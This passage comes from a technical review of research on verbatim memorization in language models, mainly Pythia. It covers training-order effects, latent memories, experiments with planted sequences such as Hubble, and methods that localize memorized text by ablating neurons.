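Here $\mu$ is the model under test, $\mu_0$ the reference model and $t_i$ the training step of sequence $x_i$. The reference model corrects for how hard each text is to predict, much as the earlier checkpoint does in difference-in-differences. In one test of the deduplicated 6.9B model on 20 million tokens, the correlation was not significant without a reference model. With the standard 6.9B model as the reference, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if training order made no difference (the p-value) was $8 \times 10^{-20}$.

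Because EleutherAI shuffled the data, the training order works like a randomized experiment. No property of the text could make later sequences easier to predict, except by chance. EleutherAI shuffled the two versions of the Pile separately, so the order of one can serve as a control for the other. The table shows p-values for the standard models, using the order of the standard data and the order of the deduplicated data.

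| Standard model | Its own training order | The deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | $9.6 \times 10^{-24}$ | 0.15 |
| 2.8B | $5.1 \times 10^{-62}$ | 0.35 |
| 12B | $1.3 \times 10^{-184}$ | 0.95 |

These p-values are tiny because the samples are very large; the effect itself is small. Kuditipudi and colleagues report correlations between 0.001 and 0.1 across the models they tested. With the 100,000 sequences they describe for Pythia, the p-values in the table correspond to correlations of about 0.03 for the 1.4B model and 0.09 for the 12B model. Even at 0.09, training order accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in rank. These correlations are rough estimates, because the 20-million-token test on the deduplicated 6.9B model used more text but found a much weaker result than the one in another table in the paper ($7.7 \times 10^{-135}$). But the increase with model size agrees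 with what Lesci and colleagues found.

In the same test, the log-likelihoods of the current "deduplicated" 2.8B model follow the order of the standard Pile ($p = 1.2 \times 10^{-60}$) and show no relation to the deduplicated order ($p = 0.91$). Together with the comparison of weights described earlier, this makes it very likely that the model was trained on the standard Pile. The log-likelihoods of the original v0 version do follow the deduplicated order, so the mistake probably happened when EleutherAI retrained the suite.

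Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the traces last a long time. They took sequences from the first 70,000 steps of a deduplicated model's training and tested the same model at step 140,000. They could still detect the order of the sequences ($p = 2.23 \times 10^{-66}$), although the model had by then repeated part of its data in a new order. This result is compatible with Lesci and colleagues' finding that the effect levels off after about 25,000 steps only if the levelling off is incomplete or its height differs between sequences. Otherwise, sequences that were all at least 70,000 steps old would no longer show any order.

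The two results are consistent if forgetting continues very slowly, or if the effect settles at a higher level for text the model trained on at a lower learning rate. Lesci and colleagues could easily have missed such small differences because they had only 100 sequences per period, while Kuditipudi and colleagues used 40,000 sequences for this comparison.

Fine-tuning doesn't easily erase the traces either. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia, and for 25 of them at least one version of the test gave a p-value of $10^{-8}$ or lower. The four exceptions were all fine-tuned from the 1.4B models. Three of them had also become much worse at predicting the original training text, so hiding a model's origin by fine-tuning may make the model considerably worse.

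In one of their side experiments, on OLMo-7B, an open model from another developer, 64-token passages from the start of a training sequence gave a stronger memorization signal than passages from further in. The researchers tested each passage without the text before it, which probably weakened the signal for later passages because those had always followed other text in training. A fair test of a prompt from the middle of a Pythia sequence may therefore need to include the preceding text.

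### Sequences that appear only once

Average effects can hide what happens to individual sequences, which Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) followed through later training in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. (This Duan is not the Duan of the membership inference study.) They selected sequences that appeared only once, early in the training of the deduplicated 1B model, and that didn't compress well, since sensitive information is likely to have these traits. They then tested the model every 3,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 43,000.

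At each checkpoint, the researchers prompted the model with 32 tokens and compared the next 64 tokens it generated with the original text. They measured the difference by Levenshtein distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. It ranges from 0 for a perfect copy to 64. Unlike the memorization score, it doesn't count everything after a single extra word as wrong.

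Duan, Khona and colleagues expected the model to forget these sequences steadily, but found no overall trend. From one checkpoint to the next, a sequence's distance rose about as often as it fell. The spread of the distances didn't grow over time, as it would have in a random walk. Some sequences that the model could not reproduce at step 10,000 appeared almost word for word by step 19,000, although the model had not trained on them again. The researchers call these "latent" memories.

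The flat average is weak evidence that memories persist, because most of it comes from sequences that the model never memorized and so couldn't forget. The model had not memorized the vast majority of the sequences at either of the first two checkpoints. The sequences that dropped out of the memorized set and later returned are more informative.

Duan, Khona and colleagues then tried to recover latent memories. They selected sequences with a distance above 50 at step 10,000 and below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 copies of the model from step 10,000, added a little random noise to the weights of each, and kept the continuation closest to the original. This recovered many of the latent sequences, but not sequences that the model had trained on without memorizing or had not yet trained on. Generating 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four levels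 of randomness did not recover the latent sequences. They conclude that later training affects these memories much like random noise, sometimes hiding them and sometimes bringing them back.

This result matters for privacy because a sequence could appear unmemorized in a test at the final checkpoint and still be recoverable. An attacker would have trouble using the method as it stands, because choosing the best of 200 continuations requires the true text. Latent sequences also had a much lower loss than the other groups, so a developer who already has the sensitive text could check its loss instead.

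It is less clear that one exposure created these memories. Both examples in the paper contain standard wording. One is an automatic message in Spanish from an Ubuntu help channel, and the other is a website's disclaimer about product claims. At step 15,000, the model's version of the Ubuntu message included a command for joining the channel that isn't in the original, which suggests the model had learned from other versions of the message. The researchers counted a text as a repeat only if it shared at least 30 tokens in a row with the original, so they would have missed a template whose details change every 20 tokens.

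Their comparison with new text doesn't rule this out either. They chose the latent sequences because the model later came close to reproducing them, which favours sequences that are easy to predict. The sequences the model had not yet trained on didn't have to meet this condition. A better control would use new sequences with a loss as low as that of the latent ones. If adding noise to the weights recovered those too, the method would be finding predictable text rather than hidden memories. Running the method on the checkpoint from just before the model trained on each sequence would be another useful test.

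### Recency and the Poisson result

In the Poisson test of the 12B models, memorized sequences were spread evenly over the training order. Lesci and colleagues, however, found that models remember recent text better. They attribute the disagreement to different measures of memorization and different statistical methods. Several findings support this explanation.

The clearest example is the 70M model, which had memorized more than 400,000 sequences, most of them recitations, even though Lesci and colleagues found that training on a sequence had no lasting effect in this model. Many exposures to the same text left a measurable trace, although a single exposure on average did not. The position of any one copy in the training order is therefore little help in determining when the model memorized the text.

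Training on a sequence can also raise its log-likelihood without changing the model's output. If a token's probability rises from 5 percent to 6 percent, greedy decoding will usually still choose a different token. Lesci and colleagues repeated their analysis using the share of tokens that the model ranks first, which is closer to the 32-token test. For the 410M model, they mostly could not detect even the immediate effect that they had found using log-likelihood.

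The Poisson test could easily have missed a recency effect limited to rare text. Suppose that only recollections, which make up about 13 percent of the deduplicated 12B model's memorized sequences, depend on training order. Suppose also that their frequency rises from 20 percent below average at the start of training to 20 percent above average at the end. The overall rate would then range over

$$\pm \; 0.13 \times 20\% = \pm \; 2.6\%$$

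This would increase the standard deviation of the counts by less than 0.1 percent, which no one could see on a quantile-quantile plot.

The two results are therefore compatible, but recency can affect more than log-likelihood. Amber, the other fully open model, memorized its most recent data much more than earlier data. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found a faint effect in text that Pythia generated. They counted how often eight-token strings in the output of the deduplicated 6.9B model matched strings in each batch from the first 100,000 steps. At step 100,000, later batches had more matches, with a median p-value of $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ for 19.2 million tokens of output. The effect was too small to detect with 640,000 tokens (median p-value 0.30), and by the end of training it was undetectable even with 19.2 million (0.29).

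Nobody has shown how much training order changes the number of rare sequences that Pythia reproduces word for word. For the standard models, researchers could measure this by taking sequences that appear only once in the training data and plotting the share memorized against the training step at which they appeared.

Lesci and colleagues advise developers to use early batches for text that a model should not memorize. Their results support this for text that appears once, although the benefit may be small. To move duplicated text, developers would have to find every copy, and they could then delete most of the copies instead.

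## Inserting new sequences into Pythia's training

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts resumed training from Pythia checkpoints with new text mixed into the data. This let them choose which new texts the models trained on, how often and when, which researchers can't do when they study EleutherAI's finished training runs. After a single exposure, the models could reproduce only short stretches of a passage, and longer recall took repeated exposure.

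### Two copies of a checkpoint

The experiment starts with two copies of the same checkpoint. The control copy continues training on the Pile. The treatment copy trains on the same data in the same order, except that new sequences replace a few of the originals at a set frequency, such as one in every 50,000. If only the treatment copy can then reproduce a new sequence, the insertion must be the reason. Lesci and colleagues had to estimate how a model would have performed if it had not trained on a group of sequences, but here researchers can use the control copy to measure this directly for each sequence.

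Huang and colleagues collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from documents published after 2020, when the Pile's text ends. The sources include Wikipedia articles, BBC news, scientific papers, code in three new programming languages, and quotations from novels. They used two search tools to check that no passage shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. They also made a shuffled version of each passage, with the same tokens in random order, which a model can't complete from its knowledge of language.

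Resuming the training properly requires the optimizer's running averages, which EleutherAI had not released for these checkpoints. A new Adam optimizer has no past gradients to average, so after its built-in correction for this, the first step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2}} = w_{\text{old}} \pm \eta$$

Every weight moves by the full learning rate $\eta$, however small its gradient $g$, so the first few batches have far too much influence. Huang and colleagues therefore rebuilt the averages for most experiments. They trained an earlier checkpoint on a million examples with a new optimizer and carried over the resulting averages. Averages from the start of training and from around step 80,000 led to the same ranking of checkpoints.

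To measure how much of a passage a model had memorized, the researchers prompted it with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from the passage and generated the next 64 by greedy decoding. The memorized length is the longest run of correct tokens at the start of any of these continuations. They left out prompts that already contained the first eight tokens of the correct continuation.

This test is more thorough than prompting only with the opening of a sequence, but the memorized length isn't zero for text a model has never trained on. Suppose that a model predicts each token of a 224-token passage correctly with probability $p = 0.5$, independently of the others. Its longest run of correct tokens will be about

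$$\log_{1/p}\left(n(1-p)\right) = \log_2(224 \times 0.5) \approx 7$$

A memorized length of 12 tokens can therefore include several that the model could have predicted anyway.

### A single exposure

To test single exposures, Huang and colleagues took the 2.8B and 6.9B models at step 80,000, put a new passage in the first batch and trained for 200 steps. They used 16 of the passages and their shuffled versions. At a batch size of 128, the 6.9B model reproduced an average of 12 tokens of a passage at its peak. Shuffled text averaged about 5 tokens at every batch size and model size. Memorization of the unshuffled passages fell as batch size increased, and Pythia's original training used batches eight times as large as 128. The researchers conclude that models smaller than 6.9B are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence from one exposure.

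The conditions were more favourable to memorization than Pythia's real training. The researchers used a new optimizer for this test, which exaggerates the effect of the first batch. They also raised the learning rate. (The paper says it was about twice the original rate for both models, but the original rate it gives for the 2.8B model makes it only about a third higher.) And they shortened the training sequences to 224 tokens, so the inserted passage made up 1/128 of its batch. In a real Pythia batch, a passage of that length makes up

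$$\frac{224}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx \frac{1}{9{,}400}$$

which is about 73 times less. The result is therefore good evidence that one exposure is rarely enough.

A sample of 16 passages is too small to rule out exceptions, though. Even if none of them had reached 32 tokens, the true rate could be as high as 17 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. A rate of one in 10,000 would still amount to more than 14,000 of Pythia's training sequences.

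The memorized length peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained the open model OLMo-2-1B with changes to its data and saw a similar delay, with the loss on a batch lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it. Both papers suggest that the delay may come from Adam's running average of gradients, which keeps updating the weights with gradients from earlier batches. At the standard setting, an old gradient's contribution shrinks by a tenth at each step, so $0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$ of it remains after 25 steps. This could explain a peak at 25 steps but is unlikely to explain one at 100.

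A statistical test can detect some sequences that appeared only once in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk added canaries (artificial markers that make a text easier to identify later) to conversations in the training data. A conversation that appeared once with a rare token at the end was somewhat detectable. Random noise added to the token embeddings during training was easier to detect. A test based on loss did not detect ordinary text that appeared once.

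### Four kinds of apparent single-exposure memorization

Huang and colleagues also examined rare text that Pythia seemed to have memorized in its original training. They took 2,500 sequences that the deduplicated 6.9B model had memorized, chose 16 tokens from the memorized part of each, and counted how often these appeared in a sample of about 10 million training sequences. For 94 percent of the memorized sequences, the tokens appeared at least once per 5 million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole deduplicated Pile. The researchers sorted the other 6 percent, about 150 sequences, by hand.

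| Kind | Share | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard wording with details that the prompt usually supplies | Java methods that repeat a variable name |
| Variation | 21% | A common text with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A psalm with numbered verses |
| Induction | 17% | A series or repetition that the model can continue | Rows of numbers that rise by one |
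| Composition | 8% | Frequent patterns combined by a rule that the prompt shows | Drug combinations followed by their abbreviations |

The paper's examples appear once or twice in the training data, and a checkpoint from before the model trained on each sequence could already produce it or a close variant. This is better evidence than a count of copies because it shows what the model could do without that exposure. But where the earlier checkpoint produced only a close variant, the later exposure may have taught the model the exact wording. The paper doesn't report how many of the 150 sequences passed this check.

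The four kinds are "illusions" in different ways. A model can continue a row of numbers without having memorized it. It has probably memorized the psalm, but from other copies that an exact search doesn't find.

Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the same idea by removing text. They found 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B had memorized by step 90,000, replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy, and retrained the model. Given the first 25 tokens of each memorized sequence, the retrained model completed the next 25 correctly in 74.4 percent of cases. Many of the memorized documents were licences and other standard text, so near-copies probably remained in the data. Even so, this shows that a model can reproduce a sequence exactly without having trained on it.

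### Later checkpoints, larger models and shuffled text

As described earlier, Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints and the larger model memorized more of the inserted text. They take this as evidence that better language models memorize more. For this comparison, they trained every checkpoint on the same data, and used the same learning rate for all checkpoints of a given size. The 2.8B model had 20 exposures to each passage and the 160M model 40. (The doubt about which version of the Pile the 2.8B model trained on matters little here, because neither version contains the new passages.)

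Lesci and colleagues found that a text had the strongest immediate effect early in Pythia's original training, when the learning rate was high. Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they used the same learning rate for all checkpoints. The two results are compatible if later checkpoints are better at memorizing but the falling learning rate reduces the effect of each exposure. The two studies also measured memorization differently.

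Later checkpoints may do better partly because they predict text better, which would lengthen the runs of correct tokens without any memorization. But later checkpoints also memorized more of the shuffled passages, whose order is random, and this helps rule out better prediction as the whole explanation.

The original passages were still easier to memorize than the shuffled ones in every case but one, the 2.8B model at step 10,000. A likely reason is that a model only has to store what it can't predict. The information needed to specify a text is roughly

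$$\text{bits} = \text{number of tokens} \times \log_2(\text{perplexity})$$

At a perplexity of 8, a 32-token passage needs $32 \times 3 = 96$ bits. If shuffling raises the perplexity to 4,096, it needs $32 \times 12 = 384$ bits.

This result is evidence against the idea that models memorize strange text most easily because its rare tokens act as unique labels. However, the perplexity of memorized shuffled text fell faster during training, and Bordt and Pawelczyk found that rare tokens were the easiest canaries to detect. Unusual text may therefore leave a stronger statistical trace but be harder to reproduce in full.

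### Hubble and other models trained from scratch

Huang and colleagues inserted text into short continuations of Pythia's training, with smaller batches and shorter sequences than the original. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided these compromises in *Hubble* by training a suite of models from scratch. The core suite has models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text in batches the same size as Pythia's. Each combination of model size and token count has a "standard" model, trained only on the web text, and a "perturbed" model, also trained on planted text such as book passages, invented biographies and test questions.

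The researchers randomly chose how many copies of each planted text to include, from 0 to 256. Texts with no copies show what a perturbed model can do with similar material it has not trained on, and the standard models provide a second comparison. Before training, the researchers removed web documents that matched the planted text so that the copy counts would be accurate.

The table shows how well a loss-based membership attack identified planted passages from little-read books. All three models were trained on 500 billion tokens. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

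| Copies | Perturbed 1B | Perturbed 8B | Standard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

The standard model never trained on these passages, so its scores show how far the AUC can differ from 0.5 by chance. The 8B model's AUC of 0.539 after one copy is barely above that level. But in the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question and its answer raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

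Models needed more copies of a passage to reproduce it exactly than to show a measurable change in loss. For the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found a significant difference in loss on Wikipedia passages at 4 copies, but exact matches became more common only at 16.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, found a similar threshold. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens that included book passages repeated up to 128 times. With a 50-token prompt, no model reproduced the next 50 tokens of any passage with fewer than 8 copies. At 8 copies, the largest model did so for two of 500 passages. At 128 copies, it reproduced 8,000 tokens from each of 248 of the 500.

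In these runs, Xu and colleagues placed the passages at the start of the 8,192-token training sequences, and recall fell sharply when the prompt began even slightly further in. In a separate experiment, they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each sequence so that the sensitive text appeared later, which made it significantly harder to extract. Their threshold might therefore be higher for text in the middle of a sequence.

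Like the Pythia experiments, all these results indicate that models need repeated exposure to reproduce ordinary text, and that larger models need less of it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite the Hubble models as further support for this. But the number of copies needed in one experiment may not apply to another, because it depends on how close together the copies are. Huang and colleagues inserted a passage at least once every 50,000 sequences of 256 tokens, or every 12.8 million tokens. Hubble's most repeated texts appeared about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller dataset.

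The size of the dataset had a large effect for the same reason. With the same number of copies, Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less in nearly all tests than those trained on 100 billion. A fivefold increase in the data makes each text five times rarer and gives the model more time to forget it between copies. The longer training also produced better models, which Huang and colleagues found memorize more, but they kept the frequency of the inserted text constant, while Wei and colleagues kept the number of copies constant. The rarer exposure seems to have had a larger effect than the improvement in the model.

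Wei and colleagues also trained six 1B models with all the planted text confined to one half or one quarter of training. The model trained on the text only in the first quarter had not memorized it by the end of training, while the one trained on it only in the last quarter memorized more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. In checkpoints of the models with text confined to one quarter, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the model was training on them, peaked when the copies ended, and then declined.

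These results support Lesci and colleagues' finding that Pythia remembers recent text better, and extend it to text that a model can reproduce. The comparison between the last quarter and the whole run is less clear, because confining the copies to a quarter also puts them four times closer together. The copies are equally dense in the first and last quarters, so comparing those two is a fairer test of timing. Even in that comparison, forgetting may not be the only cause, because a model may also memorize better late in training.

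Planted texts can give misleading results if they aren't independent. In one of Hubble's test sets, many examples share a first sentence, and some of these were assigned to groups with different numbers of copies. The perturbed models scored above 50 percent on examples with no copies, while the standard models scored close to zero. Wei and colleagues traced the problem to the shared sentences and ruled out that test set for studying the effect of dataset size. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes another safeguard, screening book passages with a model trained only on web text and discarding any that model has already memorized.

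Planted texts may also affect one another. Wei and colleagues trained three 1B models, each with a single category of planted text, and found about the same memorization as in the model with all categories. But *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that in fine-tuning, a canary's measured memorization can change substantially depending on which other canaries accompany it. Huang and colleagues inserted 4 to 10 passages in each of their repeated-exposure runs, so some interference is possible there too.

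### Which tokens depend on the prompt

Huang and colleagues also studied how a model produces a passage it has memorized. One possibility is that the prompt creates a single internal state from which the model produces the whole continuation. To test this, they used interchange interventions, which replace part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part of its state when it processes another text. The internal state at a given layer and token is the list of numbers that the layers have built up so far. The test has five steps.

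1. Run the model on the prompt and the part of the memorized continuation before the token under test, and note which token it chooses next.
2. Run it on random text from the Pile and record the internal state at one layer and position.
3. Run it on the original text again, but put the recorded state in place of the original one at the same layer and position in the prompt.
4. Check whether the model still chooses the memorized token.
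5. Repeat this with other random texts, and for other layers, prompt positions and continuation tokens.

If a replacement changes the next token, that token depends on the state that the researchers replaced. For each location $l$, let $p_l$ be the share of replacements after which the model still produces the memorized token. The dependence of token $t$ on the prompt is then

$$d_t = 1 - \min_l \, p_l$$

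A score of 1 means that replacing the state at some location always changes the token, and a score of 0 means that no single replacement does. The paper's formula has a maximum instead of a minimum. This must be a mistake, because some locations, such as the last layer above an early prompt token, never affect the next token, so the formula as printed would always give 0.

The researchers ran the test on 50 inserted sequences in the 160M model and 50 memorized Pile sequences in the 6.9B model. (The paper gives the insertion frequency for the 160M model as one in 10 million examples. This is probably another mistake, because the data for these runs contained only about 2 million examples.) In both models, some memorized tokens didn't depend on the prompt, and the share that depended on it fell as the continuation went on. Tokens that didn't depend on the prompt often depended on grammar within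 the continuation, as when a closing bracket depends on the opening one. Most of the tokens that depended on the prompt relied on states in the middle layers, which suggests that the model uses more than the exact words.

Changing the prompt gave similar evidence. The 6.9B model still completed the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book after several changes to the name or address in the prompt, but other small changes to the wording made it write something else.

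Huang and colleagues conclude that no state in the prompt contains the whole passage. The test supports this, but it doesn't show that the model works out the remaining tokens from general knowledge. When the model predicts the tenth token of a continuation, it can also use the nine before it, so the tenth may be memorized but depend on those tokens instead of the prompt. The test can also miss dependence on the prompt, because it replaces one state at a time. If two prompt tokens each provide enough information, replacing the state of only one will change nothing.

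### Memorization and general language ability

A second experiment tested more directly whether memorization uses what the model learned from other text. Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 tokens from 120 sequences that a 160M treatment model had memorized. The control model had not been trained on these sequences, but it predicted about 25 percent of the tokens correctly. For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model and checked whether it then produced the memorized token.

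They did this in three ways for each layer's MLP. For a baseline, they copied the other states at that layer but left the MLP's input and output unchanged. They then added the treatment model's MLP input, so that the control model's own MLP had to process it. Finally, they copied the treatment model's MLP output instead. If $p$ is the share of tokens that the control model gets right each time, the share of the MLP's effect that the control model's own weights can provide is

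$$R = \frac{p_{\text{input}} - p_{\text{baseline}}}{p_{\text{output}} - p_{\text{baseline}}}$$

For example, if the three success rates are 10 percent for the baseline, 40 percent with the input and 60 percent with the output, $R$ is $30/50$, or 60 percent. The researchers tested the attention heads the same way. $R$ was above 50 percent for most attention and MLP layers, but only about 30 percent for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention heads in layers 1 and 4. The researchers suggest that these layers are likely to store memorized information.

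This is good evidence that a model produces memorized text partly with mechanisms it also uses for other text. Together with the results for shuffled passages and later checkpoints, it makes a convincing case that memorization draws on general language ability. The paper also argues against the view that memorization comes from specific weights, partly because the dependence on the prompt is spread over many tokens. That reason doesn't support the conclusion, because a model uses the same weights at every token position.

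Suppose ten neurons in one MLP each respond to a different phrase and make the next word of a passage more likely. They would activate one after another as the model writes the passage. An interchange intervention would not reveal any single prompt state that contains the whole text, even though the model stores it in just ten neurons. General-purpose parts of the model could handle the rest, such as recognizing the phrases and turning the result into a choice of word.

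The copied states have a similar limitation. They could make the control model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. Huang and colleagues see this as more evidence that the information is distributed. But the control model processes each new token with its own weights, which never learned the passage, so it would soon fail whether the treatment model had stored the passage in a few weights or in many.

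Restricting which weights can change tests more directly where a model can store text. Huang and colleagues resumed the 160M model from step 80,000 and trained only the MLPs, only the attention heads, or all the weights. When each passage appeared once per 50,000 examples, neither restricted model memorized the passages. When each appeared once per 10,000, the MLP-only model memorized about 40 tokens on average, around 80 percent as many as the unrestricted model.

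The researchers conclude that changes to the MLPs are necessary and that the existing attention patterns are largely sufficient. The conclusion about attention is well supported for frequently repeated text. The conclusion about the MLPs is less certain, because they contain 35 percent of the model's weights and the attention heads only 17 percent, and more repetition might have let the attention heads memorize the passages too. Training the MLPs alone shows only that they can store a passage when no other weights can change. The experiment trained the MLPs in all twelve layers together, so it can't show whether a passage depends on a few neurons or on thousands.

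## Switching off neurons, heads and layers to find memorized text

Researchers have used ablation to find how many neurons a memorized passage depends on and where those neurons are. If a model can no longer reproduce a passage after ablation, that is weak evidence by itself that the ablated parts stored it, because almost any damage to a model can cause the same loss.

If an ablation gave every token an independent 5 percent chance of error, a memorized sequence would pass the 32-token test with probability

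$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

so the model would fail on four-fifths of its memorized text, though its ordinary writing might look much the same. A successful localization therefore has to show three things. Switching off the chosen parts stops the target text. It leaves other text alone, including other memorized text, which is just as fragile. And it has a much greater effect than switching off the same number of parts at random.

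In an early study of this kind, *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers after giving 10 percent of the training images a random wrong label, which a network can learn only by memorizing it. They then removed neurons one at a time, starting with the most important, until the network changed its answer for a given image. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one, and in both cases the neurons were scattered over several layers. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because reciting a passage takes dozens of correct decisions in a row and labeling an image takes only one. The low count for mislabeled images could also mean that the network had little confidence in those labels, rather than that it stored them in few neurons.

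### Writing a sentence into known neurons

Nobody knows in advance which neurons a language model uses for a memorized text, so there is no answer key for checking a localization method. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created one by writing new text into neurons of their own choice. Their method relies on the way an MLP produces its output:

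$$o = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is the list of numbers the neuron adds to the layer's output when active. Changing $v_i$ changes only that neuron's contribution.

The researchers used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The test has four steps for each sentence.

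1. Start from the original model and pick 0.1 or 1 percent of its MLP neurons at random, across all layers.
2. Fine-tune only the output lists $v_i$ of those neurons on the sentence until the loss falls below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 percent for a typical token.
3. Have a localization method name a fixed percentage of the neurons in every layer.
4. Calculate recall, which here means the share of the altered neurons that the method named.

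The 6.9B model has 32 layers with 16,384 MLP neurons each, or 524,288 in total, so 0.1 percent is about 524 neurons. Someone who picked 524 neurons at random would find one of the altered neurons about half the time.

### How the five methods score a neuron

Each method gives every neuron a score for the text in question and names the neurons with the highest scores. The most direct one, Zero-Out, switches off a single neuron and measures how much the loss on the text rises:

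$$A(i) = L_{\text{without } i} - L$$

Zero-Out has to test every neuron in the model. For one sequence in the 6.9B model, this took about 8.5 hours on one GPU. At that rate, 500 sequences would have taken almost six months, so Chang and colleagues have no Zero-Out results for this model.

A method called Activations needs only one run of the model. It measures how much each neuron adds to its layer's output, on average over the $T$ tokens of the continuation:

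$$A(i) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_{i,t}| \, \lVert v_i \rVert$$

The double bars denote the length of the vector $v_i$. The score does not depend on whether the neuron's contribution makes the correct token more or less likely.

Integrated Gradients takes that into account. It sets all the neurons of a layer to zero and raises them to their real activity in 20 steps. At each step it calculates how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the probability $P$ of the correct token, and it adds up the results:

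$$A(i) = h_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha h)}{\partial h_i} \, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ is the fraction of the real activity, from 0 to 1. The final score is the average over the continuation.

Chang and colleagues adapted the last two methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, from network pruning, which shrinks a network by removing parts it can do without. Both multiply each neuron's activity by an adjustable number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, called a mask. They keep the model's weights fixed and train the masks to make this quantity as small as possible:

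$$L(m) + \lambda \, R(m)$$

$L(m)$ is the loss on the text with the masks in place, $R(m)$ is a penalty that grows as more neurons stay switched on, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Neurons that the model needs for the text keep a high mask value, which becomes their score. In Slimming, the penalty is the sum of the masks, and many of them end up between 0 and 1, which is a poor match for a test that can only switch a neuron fully on or off. Hard Concrete adds random noise while training the masks, which pushes them towards 0 or 1.

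The researchers altered 0.1 percent of Pythia's neurons, and the table shows how many of these each method found. The times are for one memorized sequence in the 6.9B model.

| Method | Time | 2.8B, naming 0.1% | 2.8B, naming 0.5% | 6.9B, naming 0.1% | 6.9B, naming 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 1 minute | 48.5% | 86.7% | 46.4% | 82.3% |
| Slimming | 12 seconds | 48.3% | 73.9% | 48.5% | 71.0% |
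| Activations | 0.3 seconds | 21.6% | 52.5% | 34.0% | 59.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 43 minutes | 18.0% | 30.2% | 29.3% | 39.6% |
| Zero-Out | 8.5 hours | 16.5% | 26.6% | – | – |
| Random choice | – | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

All five methods did far better than chance, and the two that train masks did best. Chang and colleagues suggest that these two did best because they adjust the masks of all the neurons together, while the other three score each neuron separately. If two neurons are redundant, for example, switching off either one alone may change nothing, and Zero-Out would then give both a low score.

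Hard Concrete had high recall but also selected many wrong neurons. When it selected 0.5 percent of the neurons in the 6.9B model, or about 2,600, it found about 431 of the 524 altered neurons, so roughly five out of six selections were wrong.

The benchmark also differs from real memorization. The researchers stored each sentence in randomly chosen neurons by training on that sentence alone, and ordinary training may spread a text differently. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the altered neurons may not matter for the sentence. This may be one reason why most of the methods found a smaller share of them when 1 percent of the neurons had changed.

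### Deleting the neurons found for memorized text

The second benchmark uses text that the models memorized in their original training. Chang and colleagues randomly sampled 102,400 training sequences and prompted the deduplicated 2.8B and 6.9B models with the first 32 tokens of each. They kept a sequence if the model predicted at least 90 percent of the next 48 tokens correctly when given the true preceding text, and if its own greedy continuation came within 20 characters of the original. After discarding repetitive text and near-duplicates, they chose 505 sequences for each model, five for tuning the methods and 500 for testing.

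For each sequence, they switched off the highest-scoring 0.1 or 0.5 percent of neurons in every layer except the lowest, where switching off neurons damaged all memorized text. They then measured the model's accuracy on the target sequence and on the other memorized sequences, and its perplexity on 2,048 random passages from the Pile. The table gives the changes after they switched off 0.5 percent.

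| Method | 2.8B: target | 2.8B: other memorized text | 6.9B: target | 6.9B: other memorized text | 6.9B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −53.2 points | −10.5 | −57.7 | −14.7 | +0.52 |
| Slimming | −45.1 | −7.0 | −48.7 | −11.3 | +0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | −30.3 | −2.1 | −32.3 | −4.9 | +0.37 |
| Zero-Out | −25.9 | −2.5 | – | – | – |
| Activations | −25.5 | −6.1 | −26.8 | −8.1 | +0.45 |
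| Random choice | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.02 |

Switching off about 2,500 neurons chosen by Hard Concrete made the 6.9B model lose about 28 of the 48 tokens of a target sequence. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect, but that is a weak baseline because many random neurons will contribute little to the text in question. Activations is a stronger baseline because it picks the neurons that contribute most while the model processes the text. Hard Concrete removed about twice as much of the target as Activations did.

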